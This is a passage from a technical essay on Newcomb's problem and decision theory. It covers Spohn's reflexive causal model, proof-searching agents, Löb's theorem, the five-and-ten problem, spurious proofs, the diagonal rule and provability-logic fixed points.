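Even the game with X and Y is consistent. If the predictor is perfect, the story has two models: the agent takes X and the money is in Y, or she takes Y and the money is in X. Either choice fails, as in Death in Damascus, and she gets nothing, but no part of the description is both true and false. The description would be inconsistent only if she did the opposite of the forecast, and she could do this reliably only if she knew the forecast. Transparent boxes would reveal it, but the opaque box in the standard version does not.

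Slezak answers that the agent's own reasoning prompts her to reverse her choice, so she does not need to see the forecast. She decides on one box, infers that it contains the million, and is tempted to switch to both at the last moment. But the predictor will have anticipated the switch, so that box is empty and she should have stayed with one box.

Many people feel this way about the problem, but the loop relies on two different standards. She holds the contents of the opaque box fixed when she switches from one box to both, and treats them as changing with her choice when she switches back. An agent who keeps to one standard stops switching. Under CDT, she settles on both boxes, and being sure that the opaque box is empty gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. Under EDT, she settles on one box unless she learns what the opaque box contains. Her wavering shows that she has not decided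 between the two standards, which can happen even if the problem is consistent.

Slezak also proposes an experiment that weakens his own case. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person becomes conscious of deciding. A computer could use this signal to fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the conscious decision. He thinks this would simulate the predictor and present exactly the same choice. But whatever can happen in a laboratory has a consistent description, so if the experiment does present Newcomb's problem, the circumstances cannot be logically impossible.

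Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb’s problem and its conditional evidence*, also defends the legitimacy of the problem against Slezak, Priest, and Maitzen and Wilson.

Slezak also argues that a good solution should explain why the problem has defeated so many able philosophers, and that a hidden paradox would explain it. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) explain it without a paradox. Each side's choice is irrational by the other side's standard, and neither can give a reason that the other would accept. All they can do is embarrass each other, with one-boxers asking two-boxers why they are not rich, and two-boxers asking one-boxers why they are not $1,000 richer. Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that both choices can look absurd without being irrational, and that Newcomb cases cannot test which decision theory is correct. Their account explains the deadlock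 at least as well as Slezak's and leaves the story consistent.

### Putting the decision into the causal picture

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, shows how a model can contain the agent's own decision without a loop. He had been an "ardent two-boxer" since 1976. Two-boxers usually excuse ending up poor by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find this excuse self-pitying and wrong. He now argues that CDT itself supports one-boxing.

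An ordinary causal model of the problem contains the act, the forecast and the money. Spohn adds the decision, meaning the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention to act. He calls the result a reflexive decision model. In the model's diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

```
Ordinary model:     act → money ← forecast

Reflexive model:    decision → act → money
                    decision → forecast → money
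```

In the reflexive model, the decision causes both the act and the forecast. If the agent always acts as she has decided and the forecast matches her decision 99% of the time, deciding on one box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and deciding on both has an expected payoff of $11,000. EDT calculates the same amounts, but here they are causal consequences of the decision. If we leave the decision out of the diagram again, its influence appears as an arrow from the act back to the forecast. Spohn stresses that this arrow does not represent backward causation.

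Spohn's argument depends on the decision itself being the common cause. In Ellery Eells's earlier model, an unknown prior factor influences both the decision and the forecast. An agent who knows her own state of mind then learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, abstaining does not help, but if the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would do better not to have it.

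The reflexive model includes the agent who is using it, but its arrows never form a cycle. Spohn avoids an endless series of copies by representing the agent's present decision situation inside the model in a reduced form that contains no further copy of that decision. He also relaxes his old thesis that an agent's probabilities exclude her own acts. He still applies it to ordinary models, but a reflexive model lets her predict her acts from her decisions, as she would predict anyone else's.

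Spohn finds his approach more convincing for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on whether the person drinks. By noon the person has nothing to gain by drinking, so it seems impossible to sincerely form the intention. Spohn replies that a rational person decides before midnight, refuses to reconsider and drinks. Gaifman would presumably object that nobody can form an intention merely for the sake of having it. Burgess concludes from both this puzzle and Newcomb's problem that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

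The scientist asks for an early decision, whereas Newcomb's agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. If she decides only then, her decision cannot have influenced the forecast, and the reflexive model no longer supports one-boxing. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along because she is rational, and that she discovers this commitment by deliberating. He compares this to people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold without ever having considered the question. He concedes that a decision made without any reflection sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

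## Agents that prove conditionals about their own choice

Spohn's agent locates her own decision in a causal diagram. A computer program that has its own source code and the world's can instead try to prove what follows from each act, then perform the act with the best proved payoff. Its proofs use the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. For any act the program does not perform, "if I perform this act, I get payoff X" is therefore true for every X. The program can rely on its proofs only if it never proves such spurious conditionals or never acts on them.

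### How such an agent takes one box

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if `agent()` returns *a*, then `world()` returns *u*". It then returns the *a* from the theorem with the largest *u*.

In the five-line Newcomb world, two such theorems have short proofs that work whatever the text of `agent` is. One gives 1,000,000 for "one box", and the other gives 1,000 for "both boxes".

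One of the two theorems must have a false "if" clause, but the agent still takes one box. Suppose it took both. It would then have found a proof that two-boxing pays at least $1,000,000, because it already had a proof of that amount for one-boxing, and it would also have a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000. Because the run finished, it is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the agent took both boxes. PA would therefore prove that `world()` returns two different numbers, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

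The agent benefits from being unable to foresee its own choice. If it found a short proof that it does not take both boxes, it could use that to prove that two-boxing pays a billion dollars, and it would then take both. The search therefore finds no such proof if PA is consistent. PA can still prove that the agent does not take both boxes by tracing the whole search step by step, but that proof is longer than the search allows. A commenter on the post wondered why the agent cannot reproduce the consistency argument and conclude that it takes one box. The agent would first have to prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent.

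Another commenter wrote the agent's rule of choice into the theory as the axiom that the agent does not perform an act if another pays more. The resulting theory is inconsistent. It implies that the agent does not take both boxes, so "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $2,000,000" is true. By the same axiom, the agent then does not take one box either. The program avoids this contradiction because its code refers to what it *proves* about the payoffs, whereas the axiom refers to what is *true* about them.

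True conditionals can mislead an agent. A third commenter imagines a world that pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. A malicious adviser tells the agent that if it performs act 1 it will get 1, and if it performs act 2 it will get 5. The agent performs act 2, which makes both conditionals true, the first because its condition is never met. Requiring a proof of each conditional is stricter, but it can fail in a similar way because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

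### Löb's theorem

□*C* means that PA proves *C*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □*C* → *C* only if it proves *C*. This may be surprising, since □*C* → *C* means only that *C* is true if PA proves it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, as an example. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis.

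The Open Logic Project's *Löb’s Theorem* introduces the proof with an argument that Santa Claus exists. Let *X* be the sentence "If *X* is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose *X* is true. Then what it says holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if *X* is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what *X* says. So *X* is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". It uses three facts about PA:

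- If PA proves *A*, it also proves □*A*.
- PA proves that if an implication and its "if" clause are both provable, so is its "then" clause.
- PA proves □*A* → □□*A*.

Assume that PA proves □*C* → *C*. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence *S* such that PA proves *S* ↔ (□*S* → *C*). The following argument then works in PA.

1. Suppose that *S* is provable. Then □*S* → *C* is provable too, because it is equivalent to *S*.
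2. By the third fact, □*S* is also provable.
3. From lines 1 and 2, *C* is provable.
4. By the assumption, *C* is true. This establishes □*S* → *C*.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to *S*, so PA has proved *S*.
6. By the first fact, PA also proves □*S*. Together with line 4, this gives *C*.

The sentence "This sentence is provable" resembles the Truth-teller but has a settled truth value. PA proves that if the sentence is provable then it is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence. The theorem also implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if PA is inconsistent, because when *C* is a contradiction, □*C* → *C* is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

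*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) concedes that the proof may be unsatisfying because *S* is abstract and hard to relate to the agents whose behaviour the theorem describes. It conjectures that *S* could be replaced by an entire proof that refers to itself, and poses this as an open problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant use the two programs below, slightly reworded, to show how it can end up with $5.

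```
function world():
    return 10 if agent() is "take 10", otherwise 5

function agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if agent() is 'take 5', world() is x, and
         if agent() is 'take 10', world() is y"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof has x greater than y, return "take 5"
    otherwise return "take 10"
```

The agent takes $10 by default if the search finds nothing in favour of $5, as one would expect. But suppose the search is long enough, and let *C* be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

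1. Suppose that *C* is provable.
2. The agent finds a proof of *C*. Here *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so it takes $5.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of *C* is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of *C* is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *C* is provable, *C* is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the texts of the two programs, which PA can analyse, so PA proves □*C* → *C*.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *C*.
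8. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

The agent's mistake is to treat "if it takes 10, it gets 0" as information about the $10 bill, when the sentence is true only because the agent leaves the bill behind. This is not a logical error, since *C* is true, its proof is valid, and the agent does what its text prescribes. More thinking would not help, because the agent has no false belief to discover.

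The wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, describes an informal version that does not need Löb's theorem. An agent knows that it maximizes money. It supposes that it will take $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and concludes that it should take $5.

### Which proof the agent finds first

The formal argument depends on line 2. The agent must find the proof of *C* and act on it before an honest proof makes it do something else. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. Their agent takes $10 only if it finds no proof in favour of $5, so an honest proof that the bills pay $5 and $10 has no effect on it.

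Suppose the agent instead tries shorter proofs first and acts on the first comparison it proves. The comparison in which taking $10 pays $10 follows from the text of `world` in a few lines, so the agent finds it first and takes $10. Line 2 is then false, and we can no longer apply Löb's theorem. The agent that solved Newcomb's problem also avoids the mistake, as long as its limit is high enough to include the proofs that derive the payoffs directly from `world`. It uses the largest payoff it has proved for each act, so it ignores a proof that taking $10 pays nothing if it has also proved that taking $10 pays $10.

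Vladimir Slepnev showed in 2012 that an agent can still choose badly if something else chooses its proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), the agent gets 5 for act 1 and 10 for any other act. The agent checks a proof supplied by an outside search program, *Q*. If the proof is valid and shows that some act yields *u* while all other acts yield at most *u*, the agent performs that act. Otherwise it solves the problem itself.

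Let *X* be the sentence "if the agent performs act 1, it gets 5, and if it does not, it gets at most 5". *Q* goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of *X*, then gives that proof to the agent. A proof is too short to contain a copy of itself, so *X* refers to the agent's input as "whatever *Q* returns". If *X* is provable, *Q* finds the proof, the agent performs act 1 and gets 5, and the second half of *X* is true because its "if" clause is false. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves *X*. The agent therefore gets 5 when it could have had 10, even though the proof it checked is valid.

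*Q* makes the counterpart of line 2 true by ignoring every honest proof. An ordinary searcher that tries short proofs first can avoid this failure because the honest proof is short, but Slepnev points out that it may still fail by accident. Suppose the world runs a long computation before it pays 10. An honest proof that act 2 is best must include the steps of this computation, but the spurious proof for act 1 can leave them out. A searcher that starts with the acts likely to have short proofs may therefore try act 1 first and find the spurious proof. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice for a spurious reason.

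Demski and Garrabrant also warn that spurious proofs can be short, and that they get hardly any longer when the world becomes harder to predict. But if the searcher strictly tries the shortest proofs first, the spurious argument must also establish that no genuine proof comes earlier, which may itself take a long proof. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant acknowledges that any guarantee of good behaviour would depend on the exact search order, and that nobody knew how to reason formally about this.

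Search order can matter for a predictor too. According to a comment on *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid*, if an agent does whatever a proof-searching predictor forecasts, the forecast depends on the details of the predictor's search. This is the earlier problem of an agent with two fixed points, and the search order selects one of them.

### Whether a limited search is safe

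Critch gives a version of Löb's theorem that applies to real programs, which can examine only proofs up to some length. The usual proof of the theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch measures length in characters, since a proof of only three lines could be too long for any computer to store.

Let *C*(*k*) be the five-and-ten sentence for an agent that examines proofs of up to *k* characters. The reasoning in lines 1 to 5 shows, for any *k*, that if *C*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, the agent finds it and takes $5, which makes *C*(*k*) true. By Critch's theorem, if PA proves such an implication for every *k*, then it also proves *C*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The theorem requires the limit on proof length to grow fast enough as *k* increases, and a limit of *k* characters does.

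The agent can find the proof because a single general proof in PA covers all large values of *k*, and substituting a particular agent's limit for *k* gives the proof for that agent. Critch's proof system writes numbers in binary, so a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 333 digits. The proof for that agent is therefore only somewhat longer than the general proof and far shorter than the agent's limit. An agent with a very small limit finds no proof and takes $10, while one with a large enough limit takes $5.

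Critch's main example is FairBot, the program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent will. Two FairBots with a huge limit on their proof searches both find a proof and cooperate, for the same reason that the five-and-ten agent takes $5. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and at first all of them gave the wrong answer. It can seem that each program would wait for the other until its search ran out.

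Critch derived the bounded theorem from assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can reason about its own proofs. One was that the system can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) instead proves that the length grows at most as a polynomial in ℓ, such as ℓ² or ℓ³, and shows that this weaker bound is enough to derive the theorem.

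### Searching from the best outcome down

One fix keeps the material conditional but changes how the agent searches for proofs. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that works through a finite list of possible outcomes, starting with the best. For each outcome, it checks each act for a PA proof that the act leads to that outcome, and it performs the first act for which it finds one. In the five-and-ten problem, it first looks for an act that pays $10. It finds that taking $10 does, so it never uses the claim that taking $10 pays nothing.

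Suppose PA proves that the agent does not perform an act *a*. PA then proves that if the agent performs *a*, it gets the best outcome, because anything follows from a false "if" clause. The agent therefore performs either *a* or another act that PA has shown to lead to the best outcome. It cannot perform *a*, since PA has proved that it does not, so it performs the other act and gets the best outcome despite the spurious conditional. If there is no spurious conditional, the agent acts on a genuine one.

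The method requires a device that can determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can do. It also works only where PA can prove what an act leads to. It may fail if the outcome is random, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

The agent also reasons unreliably about other programs. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the agent evaluates which act is best for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the method considers Med before High, it picks Med. The agent is protected from this error about its own choice because it can perform the act it is evaluating, which it cannot do for another program.

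### Screening out the spurious conditionals

Another approach lets the agent prove any conditional but discards the "silly" ones. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested that a conditional is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" clause or to prove its "then" clause outright. The reply was that altering the formal system could make some proofs longer than others and so defeat the test. The same commenter suggested trusting conditionals that the agent can prove without examining its own text, as in the five-line Newcomb world. This is safe but too strict, because the world may contain the agent in a disguised form that the agent can recognize only by examining its own text.

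The post argues against preventing spurious proofs with a length limit, because the right limit is a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the world's program. Without a limit, the agent may find a spurious proof first and stop. The post proposes a rule under which the agent takes any action it proves it will not take.

### Adding uncertainty

The agent could also remain slightly unsure what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent who is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. The source of the doubt matters too. Suppose an agent nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning, and it may keep going left for this reason alone.

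Commenters on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* discussed a cleaner source of uncertainty, in which the agent assumes a small chance that a program acting at random has replaced it. If one random program replaces both calls to the agent in the Newcomb world and returns the same answer each time, the forecast matches the act and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the two calls are replaced independently, each with a probability of 1%, the act gives no information about the forecast. For an agent that normally takes both boxes, one-boxing then pays $5,000 on average and two-boxing pays $6,000. The uncertainty makes every expected payoff well defined, but the choice still depends on whether the two replacements are linked or independent.

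An agent that plays repeatedly can gather data by occasionally choosing at random. It must not be able to foresee when it will do so, or it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might be profitable because the interviewer cannot predict it, but an agent whose policy is to steal would not get the job. Random trials therefore measure the payoff of an *unpredicted* act. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that normally takes one box might find that an unpredicted switch to both pays $1,001,000, and so learn to take both.

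### Evaluating a stand-in

The agent can also use the earlier method of replacing itself with a stand-in that always answers "take 10", and ask what `world` would return. The stand-in's behaviour does not depend on any proof search, so the loop that lets Löb's theorem apply is gone. People seem to reason somewhat like this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take $10 and thinks she would have to be blind to take $5. Despite that odd prediction, she still sees that taking $5 would leave her with less money.

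In Newcomb's problem, the agent still has to decide whether to replace the predictor's copy of itself as well. The stand-in also lacks the agent's reasons for acting. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on the opponent's. It defects against a stand-in that always cooperates, so the agent expects defection whatever it does. The agent therefore defects, even though the two programs could have cooperated.

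### Doing without logical counterfactuals

A conditional about what would have happened if a fixed program had returned something else assumes a logical impossibility. Philosophers call such conditionals "counterpossibles", and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general theory of them must exist. We could instead count an act as an option if the agent has not yet ruled it out, and deny that there is any further fact about what would have happened. But a faster reasoner may already have ruled out an act that a slower one still considers open, so the two may be unable to agree on whether the slower one chose well. An agent that becomes certain of its act too early can also still be misled by a spurious conditional.

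On another view, the agent's text would have been different if it had acted differently. So a proof that text *A* takes $5 does not show what would happen if the agent took $10, because its text would then not be *A*. This view avoids impossible worlds, but the worlds in which the agent has another text may differ from ours in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that the left path pays $10 and the right path $5. Programs that would go right after such a history might exist mainly in strange worlds where going right pays $100. The agent would then have a reason to go right that has nothing to do with the paths in front of it.

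### Rejecting the material conditional

The most direct solution is to deny that "if I take $10, I get nothing" can become true merely because the agent takes $5. Conditional probability avoids this problem, but it is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not take $10. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the same difficulty in a proposal for AI systems that only answer questions. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the paper proposes asking such a system what will happen on the assumption that its answer has no influence on the world. This assumption may be false, but it has to be consistent with the system's training data, because otherwise any probability could appear valid.

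Alternatively, the description can specify how the rest of the world depends on the act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) does this for agents that model themselves as part of their environment. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies stay the same when one player deviates, which can be wrong if the players run similar programs. The paper instead includes the possible functional relations between the agents in the model and uses them to evaluate each deviation. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

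With such a relation, the five-and-ten problem is trivial, because the payoff is the value of the bill the agent takes. But the agent cannot derive the relation from its own text and the world's by proving material conditionals. Demski and Garrabrant note that people who pose a decision problem have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, whereas an agent inside the world cannot observe its functional relation to its surroundings. Whoever describes Newcomb's problem must also specify whether the forecast varies with the act.

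## Options that are possible only in nonstandard models

An agent can also keep the material conditional if it makes sure that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot refute any of its options. If PA proves two different payoffs for the same act, it proves that the agent does not perform that act. So if PA refutes none of the options, it proves at most one payoff for each.

Under the diagonal rule, if the agent proves that it will not do *a*, it does *a*. Some writers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

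### The diagonal rule

The agent below faces the five-line Newcomb world, in which the predictor calls the agent to obtain its forecast.

```
function agent():
    for each option a, in the order "both boxes", "one box":
        if PA proves "agent() is not a", return a
    for each option a:
        find a payoff u for which PA proves
            "if agent() is a, then world() is u"
    return the option with the highest u
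```

The line "if PA proves" sets no limit on the length of a proof, so the agent needs a halting oracle, an idealized device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof stops if and only if the proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether there is one.

Suppose that PA is sound. If PA proved that the agent does not take a particular option, the diagonal rule would make the agent take the first option with such a proof, and PA would have proved something false. PA therefore excludes neither option, and the agent never applies the diagonal rule. PA also cannot prove which option the agent takes, since that would exclude the other one. Levi's thesis that an agent cannot know her choice while she deliberates holds here as a theorem.

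The text of `world` gives proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box, which we have just ruled out. The agent therefore finds exactly one payoff for each option and takes one box.

Whenever PA proves a payoff for every option, the agent takes the option with the highest proven payoff, and no spurious payoff can interfere. The agent is optimal in this sense, but only relative to a formal system, so its optimality is only as good as the conditionals that the system proves.

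### What happens in the other model

By Gödel's completeness theorem, every sentence that PA does not refute is true in some model of PA, so there is a model in which the agent takes both boxes.

The standard model of PA contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In that model the agent takes one box, because that is what it really does. The model in which it takes both boxes must be nonstandard, with extra elements larger than every ordinary number.

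The agent can return "both boxes" only by the diagonal rule or by a comparison of payoffs that favours two-boxing. PA proves that the comparison never favours two-boxing unless two-boxing has a second provable payoff, in which case the diagonal rule would already have applied. So in such a model the diagonal rule applies, and some element of the model satisfies the arithmetical definition of "a code for a proof that the agent does not take both boxes".

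That element is not an ordinary number, and the "proof" it codes is not really a proof, because it has more steps than anyone could write down. But the agent's text, translated into arithmetic, requires only that some number satisfy the definition, and in this model one does, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's call to `agent` returns the same answer, so the opaque box is empty and the payoff is $1,000.

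The model also contains a "proof" of a contradiction. PA proves that if there were a proof that the agent does not take both boxes, the agent would take both, and that this would also be provable. PA also proves that the agent takes both boxes if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the agent does not take both boxes. A stronger system that includes the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the agent takes one box.

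### Whether this is what would have happened

The standard model and the nonstandard one match the two models of the three-letter theory, and the forecast and act agree in each. This reading has an advantage over closest worlds because it needs no ranking. The agent also doesn't have to find its copies. A commenter on cousin_it's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, an online post available by March 2015, points out that the agent automatically treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy.

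A two-boxer wants to compare the two acts while holding the forecast fixed. No model of PA contains that comparison, because the act and the forecast are outputs of the same program and so are equal in every model. The method does not give her a reason to give up the comparison.

"If the agent had taken both boxes, there would have been a proof that it does not" is a strange thing to believe about an ordinary choice. It arises because the nonstandard model first changes what is "provable", and the act changes as a result. This makes no difference to the comparison between options as long as payoffs depend only on what the agent does. But if something else in the world also depends on what is provable, that can change too, and the payoff in the model may then differ from what the agent would really have received.

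### Why an agent that halts has no such model

If we replace the oracle with an ordinary search that stops at some maximum length of proof, the agent becomes a program that someone could run. Its run has finitely many steps, and PA can check each of them, so PA proves that the agent takes one box. The agent therefore takes one box in every model of PA, including the nonstandard ones, and there is no model in which it takes both.

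Suppose a diagonal rule has a length limit, so that the agent takes any option it can refute within *k* characters. If PA is sound, no refutation that short exists. But longer refutations exist for the options the agent doesn't take, so no model of PA has the agent taking them. The options of a real program are open only in the sense that they have no short refutation, and the model-theoretic reading therefore applies to idealized agents.

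Without the diagonal rule, even an agent with an oracle can lack a model for an option. Suppose the earlier agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome down faces the five-and-ten problem, and considers taking $10 before taking $5. Benja Fallenstein, commenting on cousin_it's post, observes that PA then proves that the agent takes $10, and so also proves that taking $5 would bring $10. This spurious conditional is harmless, but the agent takes $5 in no model of PA, so there is no nonstandard model to consult about that option.

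Another commenter thinks the explicit diagonal rule is useful in evidential decision theory. Without it, an agent that assigns probabilities to logical possibilities could prove that it will not perform an act, which would leave probabilities conditional on that act undefined.

### Prediction by truth and prediction by proof

So far the predictor has made its forecast by running the agent, so the forecast is correct whatever the agent does. If *P* means that the predictor forecasts one-boxing and *A* means that the agent one-boxes, then *P* ↔ *A*. This formula by itself has two models, one in which *P* and *A* are both true and one in which both are false.

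Now suppose that both sides rely on proofs. The agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly if PA proves that the agent takes one box:

*A* ↔ □*P*  and  *P* ↔ □*A*.

Suppose that "*A* and *P*" is provable. Then *A* is provable, which makes *P* true, and *P* is provable, which makes *A* true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if "*A* and *P*" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *P*". Both sentences therefore hold in every model of PA, which rules out the second solution, in which both are false. The FairBots of Barasz and colleagues cooperate for the same reason.

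Provability logic studies such equations in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Its formulas contain sentence letters, the usual connectives and □, but no numbers. The standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the general principles about □ that PA can prove. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (2025) explains that this result extends to other systems that contain PA, have a computable list of axioms and satisfy a mild soundness condition.

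### The modal fixed-point theorem

Let *φ*(*p*) be a formula in which the letter *p* occurs only inside boxes. For example, □*p* and "not □*p*" qualify, while *p* and "not *p*" do not. Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* states two facts about such formulas:

- There is a sentence *H*, which does not contain *p*, such that GL proves *H* ↔ *φ*(*H*).
- Any two sentences that satisfy this equation are provably equivalent.

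The first fact also comes with a procedure for calculating *H*. Both facts extend to several equations at once, as long as every unknown letter on the right-hand sides is inside a box. Uniqueness holds even for solutions that can be written only in the full language of arithmetic.

Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose that PA proves *H* ↔ *φ*(*H*) and *I* ↔ *φ*(*I*).

1. Suppose that *H* ↔ *I* is provable.
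2. We can then exchange *H* and *I* inside any box without changing the truth of the formula. Since *φ* has its letter only inside boxes, *φ*(*H*) ↔ *φ*(*I*).
3. By the two equations, *H* ↔ *I*.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if *H* ↔ *I* is provable, it is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves *H* ↔ *I*.

Line 2 fails if *p* also occurs outside a box. The Truth-teller's equation *p* ↔ *p* has solutions that are not equivalent, and the Liar's equation *p* ↔ not-*p* has none. Putting a box before the right-hand *p* gives each equation exactly one solution. The solution of *p* ↔ □*p* is "true". The solution of *p* ↔ not-□*p* is the statement that PA is consistent, which is true but unprovable if PA is sound.

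In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, when the predictor forecasts the act itself, an agent who does as predicted has two consistent histories and one who does the opposite has none. Suppose the predictor instead consults an oracle and fills the second box exactly if PA proves *A*, the statement that the agent takes only that box. The agent who does as predicted takes only the second box exactly if it is full, so *A* ↔ □*A*, and she must find the million. The agent who does the opposite satisfies *A* ↔ not-□*A*. She takes only the second box, but PA does not prove that she does, so the box is empty and she gets nothing.

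The predictor could instead look for a proof that the agent *two-boxes* and leave the box empty if and only if it finds one. Assuming PA is sound, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Box is full exactly if PA proves one-boxing | Box is empty exactly if PA proves two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
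| Do the opposite | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Each entry is the only possible result. The columns differ because a missing proof counts as a forecast of two-boxing in one and of one-boxing in the other. The description "the predictor proves what the agent will do" omits this default. Someone who does the opposite of the forecast still makes the predictor wrong, so the boxes restore consistency by allowing the predictor to be wrong.

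### Agents as fixed points

Agents can be fixed points too. cousin_it, the username of Vladimir Slepnev, describes an agent by the equation

*A* ↔ □(*A* → *O*),

where *O* is an outcome that the agent wants. The agent performs the act *A* if PA proves that the act implies the outcome, and otherwise does not perform it. cousin_it solves the equation for four outcomes. In the table, ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

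| Outcome *O* | Solution for *A* | Act, if PA is consistent | Does the agent get *O*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | True | Performs it | Yes |
| Always false | □⊥ | Does not | No |
| *A* | True | Performs it | Yes |
| Not-*A* | □⊥ | Does not | Yes |

The agent gets the outcome whenever that is possible. *A* and *O* are both fixed statements about numbers, so nothing in *O* depends on a variable that the agent sets. The post calls the connection between them "logical causality". A commenter objects that the name is too broad, because it suggests an account of arbitrary mathematical suppositions, such as what would follow if π were 3.

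### A derivation of one-boxing

For Newcomb's problem, let the outcome be *M*, the million in the opaque box, and let the predictor put it there exactly if PA proves that the agent takes one box. The description consists of two equations:

*A* ↔ □(*A* → *M*)  (the agent's rule)

*M* ↔ □*A*  (the predictor's rule)

The derivation uses the same three facts about provability as the proof of Löb's theorem.

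1. Suppose *A*. By the agent's rule, □(*A* → *M*).
2. Whatever is provable is provably provable, so □□(*A* → *M*).
3. PA proves □(*A* → *M*) → *A*, which is half of the agent's rule. By line 2, the "if" clause of this implication is provable too, so □*A*.
4. By the predictor's rule, *M*.
5. Lines 1 to 4 derive *M* from *A*, so PA proves *A* → *M*.
6. PA therefore also proves □(*A* → *M*).
7. By the agent's rule, PA proves *A*. The agent takes one box.
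8. PA therefore also proves □*A*, so by the predictor's rule it proves *M*. The million is in the box.

The fixed-point theorem implies that the equations have no other solution. The derivation requires no assumptions about causes, times or the predictor's record. It also doesn't require Löb's theorem. Line 3 takes its place, because the agent acts only on a proof and PA can always confirm that a proof exists.

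This agent, however, ignores the $1,000. Suppose it first checks whether taking both boxes provably brings $1,001,000, and takes one box only if there is no such proof. If PA is consistent, it never proves that a given sentence is unprovable, so line 3 fails. Solving the equations for an agent that searches PA from the best of the four payoffs down shows that the opaque box is empty. A stronger system does not help an agent whose search has no limit. If the predictor's system proved that the agent takes one box, the agent's system would prove this too, and would therefore also prove the spurious conditional that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. The agent would then take both boxes, so a sound predictor never finds such a proof. The earlier agent that searched ZFC does get the million from a predictor that searches PA, because the agent examines only proofs up to a fixed length, and any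 proof that it takes one box is longer.

### Problems that defeat these agents

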